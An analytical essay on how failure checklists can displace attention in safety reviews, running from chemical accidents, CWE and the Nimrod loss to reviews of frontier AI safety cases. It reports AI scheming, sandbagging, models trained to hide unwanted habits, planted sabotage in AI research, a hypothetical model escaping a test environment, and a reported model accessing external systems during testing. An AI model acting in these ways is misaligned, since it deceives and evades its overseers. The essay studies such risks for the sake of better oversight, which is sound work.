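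*Prevention of atypical accident scenarios* (Paltrinieri, Cozzani and colleagues, 2012) defines an atypical accident as one that ordinary risk assessment doesn't treat as credible because it departs from normal expectations. This includes scenarios nobody thought of and scenarios somebody considered and rejected. A final safety report may look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Analysts who didn't think of an explosion needed a better prompt or more knowledge of past accidents, while those who thought of one and dismissed it needed a better way to judge unlikely events. *Atypical major hazard scenarios and their inclusion in risk analysis* (Salzano, 2010) describes how researchers tried to address the second problem by mapping causes and consequences without first deciding what was likely.

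Paltrinieri, Dechy and colleagues (2012), in *Lessons Learned from Toulouse and Buncefield Disasters*, confirm that hazard identification at the two sites missed the scenarios that occurred. *Atypical Accident Scenarios* points out, however, that similar accidents had already happened elsewhere and were in the literature. This fits the CSB's finding about reactive chemicals.

Such precedents can make an explosion seem more predictable than it was. After an explosion, an investigator can search for earlier explosions of the same substance and will often find some. The original analysts would have had to pick those few events out of a much larger number of past accidents, most of which would never happen at their site. A fairer test would give new analysts the same site plans and literature without telling them what happened, and count how many predict the explosion.

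We also can't estimate *s* from these cases, since researchers chose Toulouse and Buncefield because the safety reports had missed what happened. To estimate a share, they would need to take all serious accidents at sites with safety reports and count how many the reports had covered. Even that would measure omission rather than displacement, since the same analysts might have missed the explosions without a checklist.

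### Six years to catalogue a processor flaw

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results but can leave traces in its temporary memory that an attacker can use to work out secret data. In January 2018, researchers published two attacks of this kind, Meltdown and Spectre, which affected almost every major type of processor.

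MITRE added a general entry to CWE that same year, CWE-1037, for processor optimisations that remove or change a program's security protections. More specific entries took much longer:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | Researchers publish Meltdown and Spectre |
| 2020 | MITRE and Intel extend CWE to hardware weaknesses |
| September 2021 | A security company submits CWE-1342, on data left behind by instructions run early |
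| September 2023 | Intel submits CWE-1420, a broader entry for leaks of this kind |
| February 2024 | MITRE releases version 4.14 with CWE-1420 and three more detailed entries |

The 2021 date is from CVELogic's *CWE-1342*, and the last two are from CVE Find's *CWE-1420 Detail*. MITRE lists all four 2024 entries as new in version 4.14, so they were added a little over six years after the attacks became public.

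Drafting the entries took only part of that time. Constable, an Intel engineer, describes a two-year effort by Intel, other chip companies and MITRE. These weaknesses are hard to describe because they often come from several seemingly unrelated hardware optimisations. Dark Reading's *MITRE Rolls Out 4 Brand-New CWEs for Microprocessor Security Bugs* reports that the work was among the most complex the CWE programme had ever done. A short entry saying "Spectre" would have been quicker to write but less useful to a designer trying to avoid the next attack of the same kind.

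This case is strong evidence that CWE omitted a kind of failure. But engineers at several competing companies missed the problem when they designed the vulnerable processors, and CWE can't have drawn their attention away from it, because CWE didn't yet cover hardware.

Prompt injection, a weakness in systems built on language models, got an entry sooner. An attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them. Programmers were discussing the problem publicly by September 2022. Its entry, CWE-1427, came with version 4.16, which MITRE was already distributing in December 2024, according to its *News & Events* (2024). During the delay of about two years, many companies released products with this weakness.

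### Vulnerabilities with no type

The US government's National Vulnerability Database assigns CWE types to publicly reported vulnerabilities, but its two labels for those without a type don't give a reliable count of vulnerabilities that CWE doesn't cover. "NVD-CWE-noinfo" means that the report doesn't contain enough information to choose a type. For example, a vendor may have written only that an update "fixes a security issue". "NVD-CWE-Other" means that the weakness isn't among the types the database uses. These are only a selection from CWE, so the full catalogue may well have a suitable entry.

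Suppose that, out of 1,000 records, 150 have the first label and 50 have the second, and that half of those 50 would fit an entry somewhere in the full catalogue. These numbers are invented, but they show how far apart the possible answers can be:

| What counts as fitting no type | Share |
|---|---|
| Every record with either label | 200 of 1,000, or 20% |
| Records labelled "Other", out of those with enough information | 50 of 850, or 6% |
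| Records that fit nothing in the full catalogue, out of those with enough information | 25 of 850, or 3% |

Only the last row measures what CWE leaves out, and somebody would have to reread every record labelled "Other" to calculate it.

Even the last row could be too low, because broad entries can hide omissions. CWE-200 covers exposure of sensitive information to unauthorized parties. An analyst could have filed Meltdown there in 2018, and the statistics would then have shown no gap, but so broad an entry would hardly have led a processor designer to the flaw. Florida's restaurant inspectors similarly recorded many more violations when their device replaced a broad heading with 20 or more specific ones. A useful measure of coverage for reviewers is therefore the share of failures that match an entry specific enough to help find them, which will be lower than the share with any type.

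### The Nimrod's fire hazard was on the list

On 2 September 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The British government commissioned the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is now one of the best-known criticisms of a safety case.

The Nimrod had a duct that carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. Part of it ran close to fuel pipes, through the bottom of a compartment where leaking fuel could collect. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel ignited by an exposed section of hot pipe.

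Before the accident, BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod. It was meant to identify the aircraft's serious hazards, assess each one, and establish that it was under control. The safety case listed the danger of a fire around this duct as Hazard H73. According to the Review's summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was both, and nobody had properly assessed it.

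Haddon-Cave mainly blames poor work on the Nimrod safety case. According to the summary, the work was poorly planned and rushed, contained many errors of fact and analysis, and rested on the assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that this assumption turned the safety case into an exercise in producing documents.

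A good safety record is weaker evidence about rare disasters than it seems. If a fleet has one fatal fire of a certain kind every 30 years on average, it has about a 37% chance of going 30 years without one. Even at a rate of one every 10 years, the chance is about 5%. Age and later modifications can also make an aircraft more dangerous than it was during the years its record covers.

The list itself seems to have done little harm. The form contained the right hazard and a visible warning that nobody had finished dealing with it, so a longer list wouldn't have helped. Still, the summary calls the safety case a "tickbox" exercise, and people who see their task as filling in a form may think less about what they write. A rule against approving the safety case while a potentially catastrophic hazard was open might have helped, as long as people didn't respond by closing hazards without doing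 the work.

### Estimating the listed share from accidents

We can't take *s* in the break-even formula directly from CSB's figures, which would put it between 30% and 50% for OSHA's list, depending on the cases that CSB couldn't classify. This is because *s* is a share of all failures present before a review, while an accident record contains only those that reviewers and other safeguards didn't stop. The record therefore leaves out failures that the list helped reviewers stop.

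We can correct for this. Let *r* be the listed share of recorded accidents, and suppose that reviewers with the list find and fix a proportion *a* of the listed failures and *b* of the unlisted ones. If the remaining failures are all equally likely to cause a recorded accident, then

*s* = *r*(1 − *b*) / [*r*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*)]

In the invented example used to introduce the break-even formula, reviewers with the list found 65% of the listed flaws and 30% of the unlisted ones, and the list broke even at a share of 29%. With those detection rates, the lower ends of CSB's ranges give:

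| List | Listed share of accidents (*r*) | Listed share of failures before review (*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA | 30% | 46% |
| EPA | 20% | 33% |

With the correction, OSHA's and EPA's lists are both above the break-even share. Without it, OSHA's list would appear barely to break even and EPA's to do more harm than good.

The full correction is probably too large for these data. OSHA adopted its standard in 1992 and EPA adopted its rule in 1996, so many of the incidents happened before either list could have prevented them. The true figures probably lie between the two columns. CSB also describes its data as a sample of recent incidents, and any search of public records will miss accidents that nobody reported.

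With accident records, we can count deaths or financial losses instead of accidents to get the share of harm caused by listed failures. We can use this share in place of *s* without estimating *w*, the relative severity of unlisted failures, because the count of harm already includes it. We still have to correct for prevented accidents. Also, one disaster can dominate a count of deaths, so the estimate may change a great deal from one decade to the next.

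### Why coverage falls when technology changes

A list can lose coverage even if nobody removes an entry. Suppose that a technology has *N* possible kinds of failure at any time, that *n* new kinds become possible each year as old ones disappear, and that each new kind takes *d* years to reach the list. If everything older is on the list, about *n* × *d* kinds are missing at any moment, so the listed share of kinds is

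1 − *nd* / *N*

With 100 kinds of failure, two new ones a year and a delay of six years, 12 kinds are missing and the list covers 88%. If ten new kinds appear each year and the delay stays the same, 60 are missing and coverage falls to 40%. Cutting the delay to two years would raise coverage to 80%. The formula treats every kind as equally common, so actual coverage would be lower if new kinds of failure caused more than their share of accidents.

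OSHA's list shows that slow maintenance can also leave the hazards of an older technology off a list. When OSHA adopted the list in 1992, it relied on ratings from 1975, and OSHA still hadn't updated it when the CSB reported ten years later. The explosions at Toulouse and Buncefield also involved familiar substances, ammonium nitrate at Toulouse and petrol at Buncefield.

People who maintain a list can shorten only the delay between the discovery of a failure and its entry on the list. That delay was about six years for the detailed entries on Meltdown and Spectre. But processors had been running instructions early since the 1990s, so the weakness had existed for some two decades before anyone could have proposed an entry for it.

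## How AI safety cases are reviewed and what reviewers have found

Frontier AI changes quickly, so any list of its possible failures will probably go out of date quickly too. Developers and regulators have written such lists anyway, because reviewers need a starting point. Most of the lists are short and name broad kinds of risk, and at least one requires companies to look for risks that aren't on it.

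### The lists a review starts from

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards while it is still in development. A second group of categories, meant for further research, has no thresholds. It includes sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI can therefore list a risk before anyone knows how to measure it, but only if someone has thought of it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed external systems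 during an internal cybersecurity test.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels for three kinds of risk: misuse by people, AI that automates machine-learning research, and misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that these categories leave out combinations, such as a person misusing a model that is also misaligned. The framework also doesn't cover mistakes by a model or harm that emerges from many agents interacting, although DeepMind had discussed both in an earlier paper. OSHA's list similarly omitted reactive chemicals whose hazards were already in the literature.

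The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, deals more directly with unlisted risks. It specifies four systemic risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also compile their own list of other possible systemic risks, starting from broad areas such as public health, public security and fundamental rights. This requires them to search for unlisted risks, whereas a catch-all category only provides a place to record them.

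It is hard to tell how much this second duty adds in practice. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI (OpenAI, 2026). According to Aesop Academy (2026), the framework covers cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are the Code's four. If that summary is complete, the open search hasn't yet added a fifth. Perhaps no other risk qualifies, or perhaps people who begin with four good examples find it hard to think of another. The framework applies mainly to released models. For models used only inside OpenAI, it covers some risks from circumventing oversight.

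Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, worry that AI assurance may address the wrong risks altogether. They argue that the commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 concentrate on malicious users of very capable future systems, and that nobody has explained how these hazards were chosen. Imperfect AI in ordinary use could also do great damage, for example by making people worse at their jobs or spreading mistrust of institutions. A developer could fairly reply that a framework for catastrophes was never meant to cover harms from ordinary use, but passing it would then show only that a model is safe from the catastrophes it covers.

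Safety case templates fix the form of the argument but leave most of the content open. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence, and provides templates that connect them. A developer might claim that a model can't carry out a certain kind of cyber attack, argue this by comparison with an existing system, and support the comparison with test results. The developer chooses the attack, the comparison and the tests. Such a template names no hazards, so it can't omit a particular one, but it also doesn't help the developer think of any, and a developer can complete it while missing some. The paper does provide for capabilities that developers discover during testing, so a case can be extended to cover them.

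### The position in late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. The investigations leave the most room for failures missing from a checklist, because they start from incidents that have happened, whether or not anyone foresaw them.

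OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* appeared. It required one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Researchers work with new models in sealed-off environments. Once staff use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. For released models, it adds protection against misuse by the public.

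According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) are also evaluating its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The protocols cover each assessment's scope and how disputes are handled, both of which could affect whether an assessor can pursue a concern that nobody had anticipated.

The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has agreed what they should check. OpenAI has backed two Californian bills, one on independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors.

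### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't intend. The case had two main claims. The first was that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are using it. The second was that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both are necessary, showing that the model lacks one is enough to make the case.

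Barrett and colleagues reviewed this case from the outside. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification of the main claim at the start and comments on a draft near the end.

They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed from earlier safety case practice. Its users set out claims, arguments and evidence, and justify each step from one to the next. They aim for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The team worked in roughly this order:

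1. After studying the method, each member read the case alone and wrote down initial doubts.
2. The team examined the scope, asking what decision the case was meant to support, what system it covered, what counted as severe harm and how long the case would stay valid.
3. They compared the structure of the argument with the rules for claims, arguments and evidence.
4. Two members took one branch each, looked for defeaters in every element, and then criticised each other's work.
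5. The team drew its own model of the deployed system, with 11 components, and brainstormed ways it could lead to severe harm.
6. They weighed the test results and compared the underlying theory with the cited literature and with real accidents.
7. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion.

The next table sorts their main concerns. A careful reader with a checklist about structure would probably have found those in the middle column, but finding those in the right column required some knowledge of AI, software or the cited research.

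| Part of the case | Visible from the structure | Needed knowledge of the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | It covers any severe harm, but the argument covers only scheming, and "severe harm" has no definition | An employee could cause severe harm by giving a model too much access, even if the model had neither ability |
| Need for situational awareness | "Basic" awareness has no definition | One of the papers cited in support also discusses alignment failures that don't need it |
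| Human oversight | The diagram refers to "threat modelling and examples" that the paper doesn't provide | In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers despite ordinary oversight |
| Tests of awareness | The pass mark is arbitrary | Nine of the 11 tests depend on noticing that a configuration file needs changing |
| Tests of stealth | No argument connects the results to the claim | Only two of the five tests give meaningful support |
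| Deployed system | It is unclear whether "internal" means DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | Surrounding software can supply missing information and split a harmful plan into harmless-looking steps |

DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters in the published list from step 4. Of the other ten, about three are visible from the structure alone, five needed technical knowledge or a close reading of the sources, and two fall in between, though another reader might sort a few differently. The guidance for this notation discourages arguments in which either of two claims would be enough, so a checklist would have flagged DeepMind's use of one. But a reviewer needs to know something about AI to see why the argument is weak here. For example, a model with no awareness of its situation may receive the missing facts in its instructions.

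A structural question can also produce false reassurance, even a sensible one such as "Does the evidence cover the claim?" A reviewer who sees 11 tests of situational awareness may answer yes, although Barrett and colleagues found that the suite contains about three distinct tests. The developers who believed MD5 was strong were falsely reassured in the same way.

Some of the concerns are stronger than others. The CrowdStrike failure contradicts the claim that humans under ordinary oversight "cannot cause severe harm", but it was an accident, so it doesn't show how hard it would be for a model to cause such harm on purpose without anyone stopping it. The review's other main example, a 2012 trading error that cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm of $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. The reviewers also judged the safety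 case by the standards for a real deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research.

The reviewers rated the tests as moderate evidence that the model did badly at these particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the stealth and awareness that would matter in deployment.

### What the structure may have left behind

Barrett and colleagues say their structured method let them identify important concerns, but their account suggests that free reading had already raised many of them. Many of the later findings were among the doubts that team members wrote down on first reading, at least when the team combined everyone's notes. Members with more experience of AI, testing and safety assurance noticed more at this stage. All the members had studied the method the week before, so this first reading wasn't completely unaided.

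At the end of the project, the team returned to these notes and found a few significant doubts that the structured work had never developed:

- The case considers whether the model is able to scheme but not how likely it is to try.
- It treats scheming as something a model either can or can't do, although the ability could be partial.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
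- The text seems to switch between arguing that the model is incapable and arguing that people can control it.

The team says it might have developed these four doubts with more time. The structured steps may have taken up the available hours, or the team may have left the doubts because other problems seemed more urgent. The HFMEA team at the London warfarin clinic similarly dropped a problem it had discussed.

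No comparison group of six similar experts reviewed the same safety case with the same four person-months of effort but without the method, so we can't tell whether Assurance 2.0 helped the team find more, made them miss something or mainly gave them a good way to write up what they had noticed. Bloomfield was also one of the reviewers, so the team's favourable view of the method calls for some caution. But the team didn't praise every step. The two members who weighed the evidence formally found the exercise useful for thinking but made little direct use of the results.

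In step 5, the team's brainstorming produced threats that were not on DeepMind's own list, which consisted of sabotage of code, research and decisions. In one scenario, a safety researcher tests a model in a badly configured environment with unrestricted internet access, and the model escapes. Four months later, as eWeek reported, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal testing. The resemblance shows that such scenarios are worth considering, but it is weak evidence for the method, since many AI researchers already worried about models escaping from test environments.

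### Language models as reviewers

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, so researchers have tried to automate parts of the review. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) gave four language models four published cases from outside frontier AI, covering a car's lane management system, software that predicts the movements of other road users, a pain relief pump and an instant messaging server.

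The models applied four review criteria from the standard for Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a common way of drawing such arguments. They cover whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its structure is correct, whether it is complete and unambiguous, and whether any defeaters undermine it. Some prompts only described the criterion, while others added step-by-step instructions, with or without an example of a finished review. Five runs of every combination produced 960 reviews.

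One of the researchers then scored each review from 1 (best) to 5 for informativeness, coherence and usefulness. Averaged over the four models, the usefulness scores for two of the criteria were:

| Criterion | Description only | With steps | With steps and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct structure | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Defeaters | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The steps improved both scores, but the models remained much more useful for checking structure than for finding defeaters. Some of the gain may come from presentation. The steps required the models to report problems in a fixed notation, so the assessor could probably tell which reviews had used them, and a well-organised list of problems can look more useful than it is.

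The four cases had no answer key, so the scores can't show how many problems the models missed. Yu and colleagues also didn't score whether any doubt was new. When the prompt only described the criterion, three of the models could point out labels that departed from the GSN standard. With step-by-step instructions, models sometimes stopped mentioning them. Yu and colleagues call this unexpected and don't report how often it happened, which would be worth counting. The change is what we would see if displacement occurred, with detailed instructions drawing a model's attention away from other faults. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones might behave differently.

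### Scoring and recording defeaters

Other researchers have asked language models to generate defeaters directly, which raises the question of how to judge their quality. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed 171 defeaters that GPT-4 produced for an adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider (though the counts for the two systems add up to 172). One defeater was that the collider's argument relies entirely on a single system to detect when the particle beam is losing intensity.

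Two experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on what the flaw is, where in the safety case it lies and why it matters. They often disagreed. For the cruise control, they gave the same "why" score to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. If each had assigned their scores to the defeaters at random, they would have agreed on about 57%. Agreement on the other points was better than chance but at most moderate.

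Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program mainly on defeaters the experts had agreed about, then tested it on those they had disagreed about. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 is perfect, but this seems to count a match with either expert as correct. When one expert gives a 1 and the other a 2, any answer except 0 matches one of them. When scored against one expert at a time, the program got between 0.43 and 0.69.

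They also define a measure of novelty but report no results for it. It measures how much a defeater's text differs from that of earlier defeaters, so it could overstate the novelty of a reworded doubt or miss a new doubt that uses familiar words.

Another drawback of the "where" score is that a defeater could lose points for not referring to a specific claim in the safety case. One of the most serious problems a reviewer can notice is that the case never considers some hazard, and then there may be no claim to refer to except the top-level one. A tool that learned from these scores might filter out the same doubts that a list of known failures omits.

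In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) consider what happens after someone raises a doubt, or "defeater". They drew 16 criteria for good documentation from 46 papers and turned them into a form for recording what the doubt is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how to respond. They complain that several published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work".

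One of their examples is a drone that must detect and avoid other aircraft. Its safety case assumed that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. In the "why" section of the card, the researchers explain that badly calibrated sensors can share the same error, and that combining them then makes the error worse. This specific problem is much easier to investigate than a general worry about sensors.

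The card's open questions help people develop a doubt they already have rather than find a new one. They could still make people less likely to drop unlisted failures, since a medical student in Berlin who had to write down why an unlisted disease was plausible might have been slower to abandon it. Gohar and colleagues haven't tested this. They filled in the examples themselves, ran no user study, and didn't compare the number or kind of doubts people raise with and without the cards.

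They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which people record many minor doubts to appear rigorous while leaving out the serious ones. A card can't prevent that, but it records who raised each doubt and how, so an auditor could notice if every doubt came from the same team or software.

### The dispute over templates

Lee and colleagues argue for templates mainly because AI safety cases are hard to compare. What one team calls a "robustness claim" may mean something different to another. If every team used the same types of claim and evidence, a regulator could compare two cases and see that one lacks a kind of evidence the other has. Lee and colleagues also propose a registry of verified cases that oversight bodies could search.

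Strigini argues that reviewers need earlier examples to judge whether an analysis is complete, and the registry might also provide these. But reviewers could learn from them what a typical safety case looks like, rather than a complete one. If the first 20 cases all leave out the same hazard, the next one will look normal without it.

Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn safety case arguments into hard standards. They think it misunderstands what a safety case is for, because safety cases come from a tradition in which the regulator sets a goal and the company explains how its own system meets it. They also fear "paper safety", where people produce a document that confirms a decision they have already made. The Nimrod safety case is a precedent. Feakins and colleagues see a similar risk in AI safety cases that developers write at the end of development to justify a release.

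Templates could make this confirmation bias worse. A template that starts with the claim that the system is safe, followed by sections for supporting arguments and evidence, steers its author towards reasons to believe the claim. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outside reviewers instead try to show that the system isn't safe to deploy. A template could include arguments on both sides, since GSN already has symbols for counter-arguments, but developers might not fill in the counter-arguments honestly.

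Aviation offers some support for the objection to standardising too early. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace all of those accidents to faulty requirements, which can result when engineers miss a hazard or misunderstand the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. If AI is similar, a template that improves the links between claims and evidence would mostly improve work that engineers already do well. But Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that verification is much harder for systems that learn, because nobody fully understands how they work, so a template may have more to improve in AI than in aviation.

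Templates can also spread mistakes. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for attaching evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyber attack, without an argument for why the evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues found the same fault in DeepMind's safety case. There is no sign that DeepMind copied the fault from the published framework, but any developer who built on that framework would inherit it. But correcting a shared template once could fix the fault in every later case that used it.

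The two sides disagree less about reuse than this suggests. Lee and colleagues want their templates to change as developers discover new capabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby think that much of a safety case could in principle come from a library of "theories", self-contained descriptions of how and when a particular assurance method works. A reviewer could then check whether the conditions for using a theory hold for the system under review, which is more demanding than checking that every box is filled in. DeepMind's case cited no outside theory of this kind, so Barrett and colleagues had to test its assumptions from scratch.

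## Review procedures that look for unlisted failures

A regulator or a standard may impose the list a review team uses, but the team can usually choose when reviewers open it, whether they search separately, and what they do with doubts that match no entry. Several experiments are relevant to these choices, although most didn't involve a failure list.

### What fixed scenarios did to an AI auditor

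In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each hide one of 14 unwanted habits, and measured how often an AI agent could discover it. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model in ordinary chat and then submitted ten guesses.

In some runs, the agent could also read results from Petri, an automated testing tool. Petri had run each model through 106 fixed scenarios, mostly about opportunities for serious sabotage, and the researchers kept the 50 most worrying or bizarre conversations. This collection directs attention to what somebody thought to test beforehand, much as a failure list would. The runs with chat alone serve as a control.

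| Habit | Found with chat only | Found with chat and Petri results |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholding information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| All 14 habits | 35.5% | 30.9% |

In the second row, the extra information seems to have displaced the agent's own questioning. The agent found this habit almost every time on its own, but missed it in 42% of runs when it had more information. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often. In half of these runs, they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Reading time can't explain this, because only the agent's own output counted towards its budget.

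Sheshadri and colleagues single out these two habits as examples, so the typical change was probably smaller. A stronger model might also make better use of the summaries. Still, overall, the losses on some habits outweighed the gains on others, as the break-even formula predicts when a list covers too little.

### Searching before opening the list

One possible remedy is to withhold the summaries until the auditor has used half of its budget questioning the model, so that it forms its own ideas first. The word-list experiments, in which late reminders did little harm, give this some support.

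In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues recommend that before reviewers read the developer's account, they work out for themselves how the system could cause harm, and ideally which parts of the argument are weakest. Reviewers should do this individually, then discuss it. The advice is sensible, but it comes from the experience of one team.

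Free search leaves reviewers less time for the checklist. If they spend 45 minutes of a 90-minute review searching freely, the remaining 45 may be enough to check ten entries but too little for 200. Free search also helps only if somebody returns to the notes, as Barrett's team did at the end of its project.

### Imagining that the system has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the usual steps in 2007. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and each person, working alone, writes down every reason they can think of. The team members then take turns reading out one reason each until they have shared them all, and the manager uses the reasons to improve the plan. A reviewer could do the same with a safety case by assuming its main claim turned out to be false.

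*The premortem*, a summary of the research, calls the literature thin. Klein cites a single 1989 experiment, in which Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened. Klein describes this as a 30% improvement in identifying reasons correctly, but the experimenters didn't assess whether the reasons were any good.

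A later experiment did assess quality. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) randomly assigned 101 experienced managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics scored the results. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding serious risks that the people on the real project had missed.

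Those missed risks are a fairly good stand-in for unlisted failures, because experts had overlooked them but the researchers knew what they were. Gallop's thesis, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem was superior in three of its hypothesis tests, which suggests that it wasn't superior in all of them.

Peabody's thesis, *Improving Planning* (2017), has more mixed results. In one experiment, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises. Teams committed fewer fouls and fixated less on their plan with a premortem than with the standard military method, and the premortem took no longer. In another, 72 people produced about as many reasons for failure with a premortem as they did by imagining the worst case. In a third, 82 people produced more with the premortem. In the last two experiments, the two methods led people to different categories of reasons. A team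 with time for two open questions might therefore do better to ask two different ones than to spend twice as long on one.

The premortem also lowers confidence. Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a flu lockdown, and imagining the plan's failure reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its disadvantages. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar effect among 53 students who assessed a university's response to a possible security breach. In a second experiment, with 43 students, they found no significant difference between individual and group premortems.

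Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and it may not last. After Veinott's students proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Similarly, a developer who addresses every failure a reviewer imagined could restore the reviewer's confidence, even though the failures nobody imagined remain.

EFCOG, an association of contractors at American nuclear sites, reviewed 39 premortems carried out over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site and strongly favoured the method. However, the experiments above compare premortems with other open methods, not with a failure list. They give reason to expect that a premortem would add unlisted failures to a review, but they don't measure how far it would offset a list's tendency to displace such failures.

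### Several separate searches

A team can have several people search separately and combine their findings, instead of changing how one person searches. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually good data on this. One researcher carried out 10 AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 dishonest versions containing 33 planted flaws. Some were design mistakes, such as training a model too slowly for it to learn.

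Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits without knowing which versions were honest. Each audit lasted 90 minutes, and the auditor could submit up to five guesses about what was wrong. The researchers gave a full point for identifying a flaw and half a point for a partial diagnosis.

| Audits combined | Average score on the 33 flaws |
|---|---|
| One | 21.9% |
| Two | 33.9% |
| All three to six | 47.0% |

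Together, the human auditors missed 16 flaws entirely. Auditors who found one flaw in an experiment could still miss others. In one dishonest experiment, all five auditors at least partly identified the slow training, but none noticed either of the other two major flaws.

The auditors submitted reports after 30, 60 and 90 minutes, so the researchers could also compare one long search with several short ones. On the 17 major flaws, three people's 30-minute reports together scored 39.0%, while one person's 90-minute report scored 25.2%. The auditors knew they had 90 minutes, and might have worked differently if they had expected to stop after 30. The comparison also excludes the time they spent writing reports.

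Part of the difference comes from auditors abandoning good ideas. Between the first report and the last, they found 19 flaws they had missed at first, but dropped 11 they had at least partly identified. They had only five guesses, so they may have dropped correct ideas to make room for new ones. A review that keeps every early note would avoid losing those ideas.

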